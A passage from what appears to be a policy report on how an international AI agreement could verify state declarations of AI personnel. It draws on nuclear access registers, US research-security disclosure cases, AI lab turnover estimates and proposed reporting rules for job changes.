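Inspectors could also test a register directly. They could ask the company to suspend an entry and check whether the cluster rejects that person's next job. They could also choose a week from the previous year and compare its badge records with the jobs people ran. Someone could falsify a form quickly, but inventing a year of consistent records for a person who was never there, or erasing the records of a person who was, would take much more work and might leave traces.

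Another weakness is that governments can change domestic rules without consulting anyone abroad. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) set the HRP rule to expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless the department extends it. The department said it would withdraw the change if it received significant adverse comments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed more flexible security rules for reactors, including changes to access authorization and less random drug testing for most employees. The commission estimated that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

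These changes may well be sensible for nuclear sites, but if an AI agreement relied on each state's own access rules, a government could shorten its declaration by relaxing them. The agreement itself would have to specify who must be listed and how often managers must confirm each entry.

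## Research-security rules that make scientists disclose affiliations

A nuclear site's register relies on the employer, whereas US agencies that fund research rely on scientists to report on themselves. Anyone who leads a federally funded project must tell the funding agency about other jobs, other funding and ties to foreign governments. A list of AI workers would need some of the same information, and often only the engineer would know about a second job or a consulting contract abroad. US agencies have pursued hundreds of scientists over missing disclosures since 2018, and these cases are good evidence of how self-reporting goes wrong and how enforcement can hurt people who had no bad intent.

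### What scientists must disclose

The current disclosure rules date from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum-33* (NSPM-33, 2021), which Donald Trump signed in the last week of his first term. It argued that China and some other countries were exploiting the openness of American research, and it told agencies to require disclosures from people with significant influence over the research those agencies fund. The Biden administration kept the policy and set out the details in the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022).

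A grant's lead scientists and other key staff, the officials who run funding programs, and researchers in government laboratories must disclose the most. They must report their employers, their other appointments (even unpaid or honorary ones), all other support for their research, and any part in a foreign government's talent program. Talent programs use money, laboratories or titles to recruit scientists, and China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. Peer reviewers and advisers report the same things except research support. Agencies should generally not ask students for disclosures.

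The guidance also lists what scientists can leave out, including finished grants, speaking fees, teaching at their own university and gifts given without conditions. Consulting that an employer permits is exempt too, but a scientist who co-authors a paper with a client has probably done research, which is not exempt. A secrecy clause in a foreign contract does not remove the duty to disclose.

NSPM-33 gave agencies 12 months to write their policies, but the main science agencies took about five years to adopt the same forms. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, adopted them in May 2024, according to Barber (2025), in *Research Security in Focus*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main medical funder, set a date of January 25, 2026, in a notice from NIH (2025). It then allowed a period of leniency that ended on May 7, according to Harvard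 Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement*. Since agencies within one government needed that long to adopt common forms, rival governments should probably start with a very short one.

The new NIH forms require less disclosure in some areas. Scientists list outside appointments from only the past three years. They report free equipment or other in-kind help only if it is worth at least $5,000 and takes up some of their time, whereas NIH previously asked for an estimate whatever the value. An assistant can fill in the form, but the scientist must certify it personally.

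NIH also requires an ORCID iD, a free number that stays with a researcher through changes of name and employer and makes it much easier to tell apart two people called J. Yang. The guidance expects services that issue such numbers to merge duplicates that people create by accident, but a researcher could still open a second record on purpose. This is another reason for the national authority to issue the numbers on an AI list.

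The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and banned one type of affiliation from federal grants, participation in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program." Roughly, such a program is backed by a country of concern and rewards researchers on improper terms, such as hiding the arrangement or handing over intellectual property without permission. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the State Department can add others. According to NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), participants cannot hold senior roles on any NSF award made after May 20, 2024. NIH's ban began in January 2026. When they apply, scientists certify that they are not in such a program, and many must certify again each year.

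NSF says it added more duties on December 2, 2025, after a government shutdown delayed them from October. Universities must now keep copies of their senior researchers' foreign contracts and provide them on request, and these researchers must have recent training in research security. NIH's policy, set out in UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*, also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to certify that they run a research security program.

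When a university certifies a grant application, it confirms that its scientists know the rule on talent programs and have made their own certifications, but it does not promise that those certifications are true. The guidance allows an agency to penalize a university for a scientist's omission mainly when the university failed to explain the rules, or knew about the omission and did nothing. A state would have to take much more responsibility for its personnel declaration.

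### How agencies find missing disclosures

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) covers 273 cases in which NIH contacted a scientist's institution between 2018 and June 12, 2026. NIH staff found 135 of them by noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published material. Another 85 came from self-disclosure and 53 from the FBI.

Scientific papers are useful for checking disclosures because they usually state where each author works and who funded the research. NSF's guidelines on research security analytics give the example of a program officer who reads a new paper and notices that it acknowledges a foreign funder the grant application never mentioned. Foreign funders expect credit just as American ones do, so scientists often published evidence of funding they had not disclosed. NSF's security staff also search Scopus and Web of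 Science, two large indexes of papers, according to Social Science Space (2023).

Foreign websites are a less reliable source. A university may list a visiting lecturer as a professor to impress applicants, or keep people on its staff page years after they leave. The FBI's case against Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, began with online searches and a machine translation of a Chinese document that seemed to connect him to a talent program. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a part-time job in Beijing from NASA, which funded some of his work, but never charged him with spying. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him.

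NSF's procedure is designed to catch this type of error. A mismatch between records is only a "potential inconsistency" until someone in the security office confirms that both records describe the same person and conflict. The office can then write to the university's grants department, which has 30 days to reply, and ask it not to take action against the scientist in the meantime. Concerns about fraud go to NSF's inspector general, who has the power to investigate.

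The officials who choose which projects to fund cannot search for security concerns or let them decide an application. According to AIP's *NSF Sets Guardrails for Research Security Analytics*, analysts in the security office cannot run searches designed to pick out people of a particular race or national origin.

### What happened in the NIH cases

NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017 and has contacted institutions about 273 of them. Cases peaked in 2019 and have fallen since. The table shows the outcomes of the 273 cases, with percentages calculated from Valdez and colleagues' counts.

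| How the case began | Cases | Serious violation found | Scientist resigned or lost job | Removed from NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 110 (81%) | 47 (35%) | 84 (62%) |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 75 (88%) | 46 (54%) | 59 (69%) |
| FBI | 53 | 51 (96%) | 29 (55%) | 36 (68%) |
| All | 273 | 236 (86%) | 122 (45%) | 179 (66%) |

A serious violation is an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, company stake or other financial conflict. About half of the scientists had an undisclosed talent award. NIH fully cleared only ten people, and 26 reviews were still open in June 2026.

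Few cases reached a court. There were three criminal convictions and three civil settlements. The government recovered money or reached a repayment agreement in 55 cases, for a total of $39.6 million, and the Justice Department was involved in only six of these. Employers imposed most of the punishment by dismissing people, accepting their resignations or taking them off grants.

People in self-disclosed cases left their jobs more often than those whom NIH staff had caught. Coming forward may not have been the reason, because the self-disclosed cases appear to include some in which an institution reported its own staff, and an institution may do that only after it has investigated someone and decided to let them go. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, which supplied several of these cases, announced in December 2019 that its chief executive and several researchers had resigned after an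 internal review. Still, a scientist who read these figures would not conclude that it was safe to admit a mistake.

NIH's defenders say that violations were rare and that the agency was usually right when it acted. An official testified in February 2024 that NIH had linked fewer than 1 percent of its roughly 40,000 lead scientists to foreign interference concerns (HHS 2024). Michael Lauer, who then oversaw NIH's outside grants, argued in June 2020 that the agency rarely made mistakes about whether a scientist had broken its rules.

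Frank Wu, a lawyer and college president, accepted the numbers but questioned what they measured. "The question is what is the denominator," he told ASBMB, the biochemists' professional society. The figures cover only scientists who had already attracted suspicion. If NIH looked hardest at people with links to China, it would mostly find undisclosed links to China, even if those to other countries were just as common. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases, and 202 of the scientists had described themselves as Asian. Valdez and colleagues attribute this to China's well-documented recruiting, which is surely part of the explanation.

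A random audit would do much more to answer Wu's question. If 2 percent of lead scientists had hidden something that NIH's checks could find, the agency could expect to find about 20 cases by checking 1,000 of them chosen at random, and could see how many involved each country. Without such an audit, the 1 percent figure measures only how often the agency had concerns, and the true rate of non-disclosure could be considerably higher.

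Reviews also took a long time. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024) reports that 61 were still open that May, nearly a quarter of those begun since 2018. An engineer named in a treaty discrepancy that stayed unresolved for several years might struggle to find another job, even if her employer made the mistake.

### The China Initiative

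The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases were instead about scientists who had not reported Chinese affiliations on grant applications, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022).

The best-known case to collapse was that of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Police arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of omitting Chinese ties from an application to the Energy Department. The prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. According to Reuters, they said they could no longer prove the case because of new information about the "materiality" of the omissions, meaning whether the omissions could have influenced the agency's decision. News reports at the time said Energy Department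 officials had told prosecutors that the form did not require those disclosures.

Materiality also decided the case of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The case began with a complaint from a visiting scholar in a dispute over research credit. A jury convicted Tao in 2022, and the trial judge threw out all but one of the convictions. In July 2024, almost five years into the case, an appeals court overturned the last one, for a false statement on a university form, because the government had not shown that the statement could have affected a funding decision.

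Judges or prosecutors dropped "a significant number" of the China Initiative's cases against researchers, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation described in NextShark's *Justice Department ends Trump administration's 'China Initiative' amid anti-Asian claims*. Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's national security division, ended the program in February 2022 after a three-month review. He said he had seen no evidence that racial prejudice drove any decision, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He said prosecutors would still pursue grant fraud cases where they found malicious intent and serious fraud, according to the Canadian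 news site paNOW.

Others thought the department was wrong to end the initiative. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Olsen of his "deep concern" (Grassley (2022)). The initiative had also led to convictions of hackers, and some of the scientists had certainly lied. In December 2021, a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, guilty of making false statements about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. His contract offered him up to $50,000 a month. Song-Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, received a 37-month prison sentence for lying on grant applications.

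The harm spread well beyond the defendants. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. The respondents were volunteers, so anxious scientists may have been more likely to answer. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organization, 42 percent of scientists of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 percent of the others.

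A list of AI staff could have the same effect. Many engineers on an American declaration would be Chinese citizens or have family in China, and they would know what had happened to scientists who made mistakes on disclosure forms. Some would avoid covered projects, including safety research.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's rule is narrower. Since May 2024, its policy on sensitive technology research has applied to federal grants that aim to advance listed technologies, including AI. The government publishes a list of about 100 foreign research organizations with military or state-security connections, most of them Chinese. Each researcher named on a grant attests that they have no current affiliation with, or funding from, any organization on that list. Past affiliations don't count. Scientists can therefore check a name against the list instead of guessing what an official would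 consider relevant, but the rule doesn't cover military laboratories that are not on it.

The United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign researchers and postgraduate students to get government clearance before they work on subjects that could help someone build advanced weapons. They submit their career history and a description of the planned research, and a university cannot let them begin without a certificate. The scheme exempts citizens of some countries, mostly allies, and doesn't apply to British citizens, so it would be of little use for listing a state's own researchers.

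### Lessons for an AI list

An AI agreement should define "affiliation" narrowly. Ingrid Dahl, the fictional engineer, might have an honorary post at a Norwegian university, a seat on a conference committee and an old friend in Singapore whose start-up she advises. If she had to declare all her affiliations, she might list three while an equally honest colleague in the same position listed none, and the verifier would waste time on the difference. It would be better to ask which organizations had paid her, or given her AI chips or access to training code, in the past year. A minimum value like NIH's $5,000 would exclude most trivial entries. The form would still miss an unpaid conversation in which she explained a training method to her friend, but no form is likely to capture that.

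People and companies should be able to correct an entry without penalty until someone asks about it. Under the American guidance, agencies promise only to take self-disclosure into account, so a scientist can't tell how much it will help. But a state could abuse an unlimited right to correct entries by adding missing people the evening before an inspection. The verifier should therefore keep a dated copy of every version and treat repeated corrections just before inspections as a warning sign.

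The guidance sensibly lists factors for telling a mistake from a lie, including whether the person knew the rule, whether there is a pattern, and when they came forward. The Chen and Tao cases suggest adding materiality, meaning whether the error would affect what the verifier does. A start date that is wrong by a week would change nothing, while a missing head of reinforcement learning would change whom the verifier interviewed. The state should have to fix both errors, but only the second should trigger questions about the rest of the list. The verifier could ask those questions without deciding whether anyone had lied. Lying is very hard to prove, and American prosecutors spent years on it.

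The verifier also needs to keep employers from acting prematurely on its questions. In the NIH cases, employers often acted more severely than the courts did, and a company that received a letter from an international inspectorate might immediately suspend the engineer named in it. The first letter should ask, as NSF does, that nobody take action until the facts are clear.

If the rules are vague, the first lists of declared people will be too short. Many scientists treated disclosure as a formality until NIH began checking seriously, and the 2019 peak in its cases probably reflects years of past omissions as much as new wrongdoing. A verifier that found dozens of unlisted people in the first year of an AI agreement should expect most of the omissions to be innocent. A later fall in the numbers would be harder to interpret. NIH's cases may have declined because scientists now report more,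 because the agency is checking less, or because people with something to hide have stopped mentioning it in their papers.

American disclosure rules apply only to people who seek federal research money. Tarnwell, the hypothetical AI developer, could train its models without applying for a grant, so its engineers would disclose nothing to a funding agency. The checks on disclosures also rely on published papers, and a secret laboratory would not publish any.

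Like nuclear access registers, these rules protect a government from its own insiders, so they would do little against a state that was hiding people. NSPM-33 lets agencies change or waive disclosure requirements for national security. That is reasonable in a domestic policy, but a similar clause in an AI agreement would let each state exempt the projects its rivals most wanted to know about.

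## Keeping the list current when people change jobs

A personnel declaration describes a workforce on a single day, and people at AI companies change jobs often. If a state submitted its baseline declaration in January and never updated it, the list would by December include many people who had left and omit many who had arrived, even if nobody had tried to hide anyone. An agreement therefore has to specify who reports changes and how soon. The right deadline depends mainly on how fast staff turn over.

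### How fast staff leave

The best published retention figures are in SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It reports that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The figures describe 2023 and 2024 and include all staff, not just researchers. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and counted Meta as a whole because its AI group has no separate LinkedIn page. Some people also update their profiles late or never.

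A verifier would need a yearly departure rate to estimate how quickly a list goes out of date. Suppose people leave at a steady rate t, meaning departures in a year divided by average headcount. The share still present after two years is then e^(−2t), so OpenAI's 67 percent gives t = −ln(0.67)/2, or about 20 percent a year. The same calculation gives 11 percent for Anthropic, 12 percent for DeepMind and 22 percent for Meta.

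*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff through public information. It includes a small check on the DeepMind figure. Of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, 13 have left the company since the paper came out in 2021, which also works out at about 12 percent a year.

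Turnover appears to be slower at the newer companies, judging by Zeki's other figures. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people into research and advanced engineering jobs for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Headcount in those jobs has grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI's growth is equivalent to a continuous rate of ln(1.97), or 0.68. Because OpenAI gains a net 4.7 people for each one who leaves, that rate is 4.7 times the departure rate, so about 14 percent of these staff leave each year. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for Anthropic. These estimates are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years, while the hiring ratios cover only one.

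Data companies also disagree. Zeki found that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025, whereas SignalFire counted two engineers hired for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Semafor added that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because both are young and fairly small. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large American technology companies at about 9 percent, presumably per year. A planning figure of 20 percent is therefore near the top of the range, which is sensible for setting deadlines.

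### How fast a list goes out of date

If headcount stays steady and annual turnover is t, the share of names on a list that are out of date after d years is 1 − e^(−t × d). At 20 percent turnover, a list of 5,000 names, roughly the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for top AI companies, will include 244 former employees after a quarter and 906 after a year. It will also be missing the same number of current employees, because the companies will have replaced the people who left.

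| Turnover rate | Where it comes from | Gone after 14 days | Gone after a quarter | Gone after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Engineers at large technology companies | 17 | 111 | 430 |
| 11% | Anthropic | 21 | 136 | 521 |
| 12% | Google DeepMind | 23 | 148 | 565 |
| 20% | OpenAI | 38 | 244 | 906 |
| 22% | Meta | 42 | 268 | 987 |

At 20 percent turnover, 1,000 people leave during the year, but comparing two yearly lists would show only 906 of them. The other 94 joined after one list and left before the next, so they would appear on neither. Quarterly lists would reduce that number to about 25. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on making models more capable, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026). Lists dated each January would show him at OpenAI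 in 2026 and omit him in 2027, so they would never record his time at Anthropic.

The number of outdated names could be larger, because 5,000 may be too low an estimate of the list's length. Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies. It counts research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. At 20 percent annual turnover, a list of that length would contain about 1,000 outdated names after a quarter and 3,800 after a year.

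The assumption of a steady headcount is also wrong for the companies that matter most. If a company grew by 97 percent a year and lost staff at 20 percent a year, a year-old list would include only 42 percent of the company's current staff, and a three-month-old list would include about 80 percent. Missing names are a bigger problem than outdated ones, because checking the entries would not reveal who is missing.

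An agreement that stopped large training runs would presumably end this growth, but departures would also stop being steady. People leave in waves when something changes for everyone at once. Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day the company's shares were due to start trading, when many employees stood to become millionaires. The agreement itself could cause a larger wave, because companies would close teams within weeks of the baseline declaration, when national authorities had the least practice in handling updates.

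### Where people go

People who change jobs are easiest to track when their new employer also reports to a national authority. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If the 244 people who left in a quarter went to these companies in the same proportions, about 146 would soon appear in another large developer's declaration, and the other 98 would not.

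Career records for a much wider group of companies also show that AI staff move mostly to a limited number of employers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It counts a move whenever someone left an AI job, identified by keywords in its title or description, for a company with a different parent. The tenth of firms that received the most people accounted for 73 percent of these moves in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. Prompt reports from the firms that hire the most would therefore capture most arrivals.

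The leading group of firms changed quickly, however. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how central they were in the network of job moves and called the top tenth in each market the core. For AI jobs in the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of core firms were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5 percent for other kinds of jobs. The AI figure was 66.9 percent in Europe and only 32 percent in Southeast Asia. An agreement that listed reporting companies in a fixed annex would have to revise it every year.

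The study is a loose guide to frontier AI. Its keywords cover so many jobs that Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American firms, and its data end in 2022, when the current hiring race had barely begun. It also excludes moves between firms with headquarters in different markets. For example, it would not count a DeepMind researcher joining Mistral in Paris, because DeepMind's parent is American. Yet an agreement would have the most trouble with these moves, since two states would have to report them.

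Some people who leave start their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's long-time chief scientist, left Google with three senior colleagues to launch Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. When Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, about 20 former OpenAI employees joined her, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*.

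The founders often move again. One of the Thinking Machines co-founders had gone to Meta by October 2025, and two more left in January 2026, with at least one of them joining OpenAI. Lilian Weng left in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Three of the five co-founders of H Company, a French start-up that former DeepMind staff launched, have also left. Pay is one reason. Fortune (2026) reported that young laboratories could not afford to match larger companies' cash packages for many employees, and that their shares might look riskier. These cases made the news because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often founders move in general, but they show that a start-up founder's entry could need updating several times in two years.

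### Ways to report changes

The simplest design is to resubmit the whole list at fixed intervals. Under the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections, a state makes its first declaration within 180 days and then updates most of it by May 15 each year for the previous calendar year. A research project that began on January 2 could stay unreported for more than 16 months. That pace is reasonable for uranium mines, which change slowly. But on a list of 5,000 AI staff with 20 percent annual turnover, about 360 names would be out of date when each update arrived, and about 1,200 by the day before the next one.

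The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires more frequent updates for chips. A state has 120 days to submit its register of chip clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. Updating the list of people every 90 days would keep the number of unreported departures below about 250, if states could compile the lists quickly. But employers would have to confirm 20,000 entries a year for 5,000 people, and most entries would be unchanged.

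Another option is for the employer to report each change as it happens. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments exchanged a complete database every six months and told each other about many changes within five days. They had sent more than 25,000 notices by the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Without Russia's notices, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to track changes in Russia's forces. A verifier of an AI agreement would be in the same position if a state stopped reporting.

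Many employers already send similar notices about foreign staff. A British company that sponsors a worker's visa normally has 10 working days to tell the government that the worker has resigned or never started. In the United States, a company that employs a foreign science graduate under the extended post-study work scheme has five business days to report that the graduate has left. A deadline of 10 working days is therefore realistic, at least for companies large enough to have a compliance office. For a list of 5,000 people, employers would send about 2,000 notices a year, half for departures and half for new hires, as well as notices about changes of role. With a 10-day deadline, at most about 38 departures would be unreported at any time.

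Moves within a company are easy to overlook because nobody joins or leaves. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors over the previous year, some to projects related to Gemini, its main language model, and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion. A biologist who moved from proteins to Gemini could become a covered person that day, even though her employer, salary and building stayed the same. The company's project-management system would probably record the move, so it could trigger the notice automatically.

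Scher and colleagues would also require states to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer. This rule should not apply to people. A researcher who needed foreign approval to accept a job would lose a basic freedom, and a government could withhold approval to delay a rival's hiring. Notices about staff should come after the move, even though a few people will then start new jobs before the verifier knows.

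A company may also forget to report a departure, and the mistake could then stay on the list for years. It would be sensible to combine notices due within 10 working days with a quarterly headcount for each project and a full list once a year. The headcounts would show where notices were missing, and the full list would give the company a chance to correct individual entries.

Employers cannot report where people go if the next job is outside the system, so an agreement could require covered people to report their own moves. When Ingrid Dahl, the fictional training engineer, left to write scheduling software for hospitals, she would have to give the national authority the name of her new employer within 30 days, and do the same for any later move until her obligation ended. Of the 1,000 people who left each year, perhaps 400 would go to employers that did not report, the same share as among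 DeepMind's leavers. A three-year obligation would then cover about 1,200 people at any time.

The duty to report a job change depends on honest answers from people who may want to hide something. An engineer who joined a secret project would presumably report a job at a plausible company. The false report would still be useful, because the verifier could ask the company what he did there. For everyone else, the main problem would be forgetting, and a small payment for each confirmed update might work better than a fine. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip as a precedent for paying researchers well to act in a state's interest, and paying people to fill in a form would cost much less.

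### Difficult cases

A new company with four employees and no chips would fall below almost any size threshold. If its duty to report began only when it crossed a computing limit, its founders could disappear from the list just when nobody outside knew what they planned to build. The duty could instead depend on whom a company employs. For example, any company that employed three or more people who had been on a list in the past three years could have to register and name its technical staff. Under that rule, Thinking Machines would have had to register almost immediately. The rule would also cover unrelated businesses, such as a restaurant opened by three former colleagues, unless the national authority could exempt them after a quick review.

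Some researchers spend months without an employer because of their contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict noncompete agreements, which restrict where people can work after they leave, to hold on to their best researchers. An unexplained gap on the list would look suspicious, so entries should allow a status of "between jobs," with the person's last employer and a way to contact them. The entry need not say where the person lives. A foreign engineer who loses a job in the United States may also have to leave the country, since holders of the main skilled-worker visa usually get no more than 60 days to find another sponsor. With quarterly updates, she could be in another country before the United States had reported that she was unemployed.

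When someone works remotely for an employer in another country, one state must be responsible for her entry. The employer's state is the better choice because it can punish the company for failing to report. It should send a copy of the entry, with her original identifier, to the state where she lives, which would then confirm that she is there. Otherwise the two states might give her different identifiers, and the verifier would count her twice. If the employer's state had not joined the agreement, the state where she lives would have to file the entry.

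**People who work in two countries.** Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for seven months of the year and in Singapore for five. Tax treaties often use a threshold of 183 days, which would place her in the United States, but nobody could be certain of her total until late in the year. It would be simpler to assign her to the office that manages her work and record the other as a second location. Her employer would then have to give notice if she got a new manager in Singapore, but not if she changed how many days she spent in each place.

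Someone on a sabbatical or other long break stays on the payroll but does no work on the project, so a departure notice would be wrong. The entry should still change, because a six-month sabbatical would be convenient cover for working at an undeclared laboratory. The company could report any absence longer than 90 days as leave, with an expected date of return. It should not give the reason, which could be an illness or a new baby. If the company also suspended the person's computer access, as nuclear plants do after a much shorter absence, the login system could generate the notice. If the person had not returned by the expected date, the company would have to send a new notice extending the leave or reporting a departure.

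It is hard to choose when to remove people from the list after they stop doing covered work. Three years seems reasonable, as long as the entry expires automatically and the three years restart only if the person takes another covered job. If removal depended on an official's decision, many entries would remain simply because nobody had reviewed them. Any limit would be a compromise between a researcher's privacy and the small chance that she would join a secret project. Waiting until her knowledge was out of date would work only if progress continued. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, methods from three years ago need 27 times as much computing as today's. If a halt worked, however, the methods she knew when she left would still be among the best available three years later, and she would never come off the list.

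### How fresh the list needs to be

A verifier could use a fairly old list to choose people to interview. If the verifier drew 20 names at random, about one person would have left if the list were three months old, and between three and four if it were a year old. Tracing them would take some time, but interviewing them might be useful because former employees may speak more freely than current ones.

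Inspections need much fresher information. Tarnwell, the fictional developer, has 180 people in listed roles. At 20 percent turnover and a steady headcount, an inspector with a year-old list would find about 33 people at work who were not on it because they had been hired since. With a three-month-old list there would be about nine, and with notices that arrived within two weeks there would be one or two. If Tarnwell had deliberately left six contractors off the list, they would be hard to pick out among 33 new employees but obvious among one or two. Fast notices would also mean that Tarnwell could blame late paperwork only for people who had started in the past two weeks.

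Prompt updates would also help a verifier notice when specialists disappear, but how much they help depends on which chips the specialists could use. Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run on 16 H100 chips, their draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. If a few engineers left to try this, a verifier that learned of it three months later would still have plenty of time to find them. On a hidden cluster 100 times larger, the same run would take about a week, so even a two-week deadline for updates would be too slow. Prompt updates are therefore most useful when the verifier has already found most of the large clusters.

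If each of the 2,000 yearly notices took half an hour, the whole industry would spend 1,000 hours on them, about half of one person's working year. The loss of secrecy would be a bigger problem for employers, since a steady stream of notices would reveal even more about their teams than occasional headcounts. Rivals already hire aggressively from each other. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple is suing OpenAI over claims that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. The national authority could reduce the exposure by passing notices on in weekly batches, without project names unless the verifier asked for them.

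Workers would face different burdens. If a company sent a notice late, its new engineer could look like an undeclared worker during an inspection, so any penalty should fall on the company. Requiring start-ups to register once they had hired three listed people would make them less willing to hire the third. Having to report every new job for three years would be hard on people who had left the field, most of whom would never do anything relevant to verification.

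Employer notices seem worth these burdens at companies that run covered projects. The case for requiring individuals to report is weaker, and that duty would be better limited to people whose disappearance would matter most. At Tarnwell these might be the 95 who met all four criteria for listing. Everyone else could leave without reporting again, and their entries would expire after three years.

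## Checking a list against payroll, visa, publication and career records

Even if employers report changes promptly, every notice reaches the verifier through the declaring state. The verifier therefore has to compare the list with other sources to find out whether the entries are true and whether anyone is missing. The IAEA has checked states' nuclear declarations this way for decades, and much of its method would work for lists of people.

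### How the IAEA compares its sources

The agency sorts what it knows about a country into three streams, as Krawec describes: what the state reports, what the agency's own inspections produce, and everything else, including tips from other governments. According to *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009), analysts keep a file on each country and review all of it, usually once a year. They check that the state's reports agree with one another, then compare them with the other two streams. By 2009 the agency was preparing more than 100 of these files a year.

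Many open sources enter the files through a database called the Open Source Information System. Twice a day it collects the latest news stories, scientific papers, company announcements, social media posts and other items that contain nuclear keywords. Software tags each item with a country, a facility and a stage of nuclear production, and predicts how relevant it is. The analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item and corrects the tags. According to Krawec, this review takes an analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

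The comparison requires a declaration. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) notes that 13 states still have an old type of agreement that excuses them from submitting an initial report. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

Even with a declaration, it is hard to conclude that a state has hidden nothing. Barletta and colleagues warn that finding no evidence of hidden activity does not necessarily mean there is none. The International Atomic Energy Agency can reach what it calls a broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. According to an EU statement to its board, the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

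For a staff list, the first stream would be the declaration and its updates, the second would be interviews and the badge and login records that inspectors read on site, and the third would be outside records about people. Krawec suggests that independent researchers could build a public AI database of model releases, papers, patents and chip shipments without any government's consent. A verifier could add the names on those papers and patents, but it should protect those names as carefully as the declaration.

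### Payroll, tax and social insurance

Eight kinds of record could help to check a staff list, and each has gaps.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Whom it misses | Could a foreign verifier see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and tax | Employers, banks, tax offices | Who pays whom, and how much | People whom another company pays | With the employer's or state's help |
| Social insurance | Government funds | Who pays contributions for whom | Many contractors | Some company totals in China |
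| Work visas | Immigration and labor agencies | Foreign staff and their jobs | Citizens and permanent residents | Some US filings, without names |
| Papers and patents | Publishers, patent offices | Names, employers and subjects | People who work in secret | Yes |
| Model contributor lists | Developers, web archives | Who worked on a model | Anyone the developer leaves out | Yes |
| Conference registration | Organizers | Names and employers | People who stay at home | With the organizer's consent |
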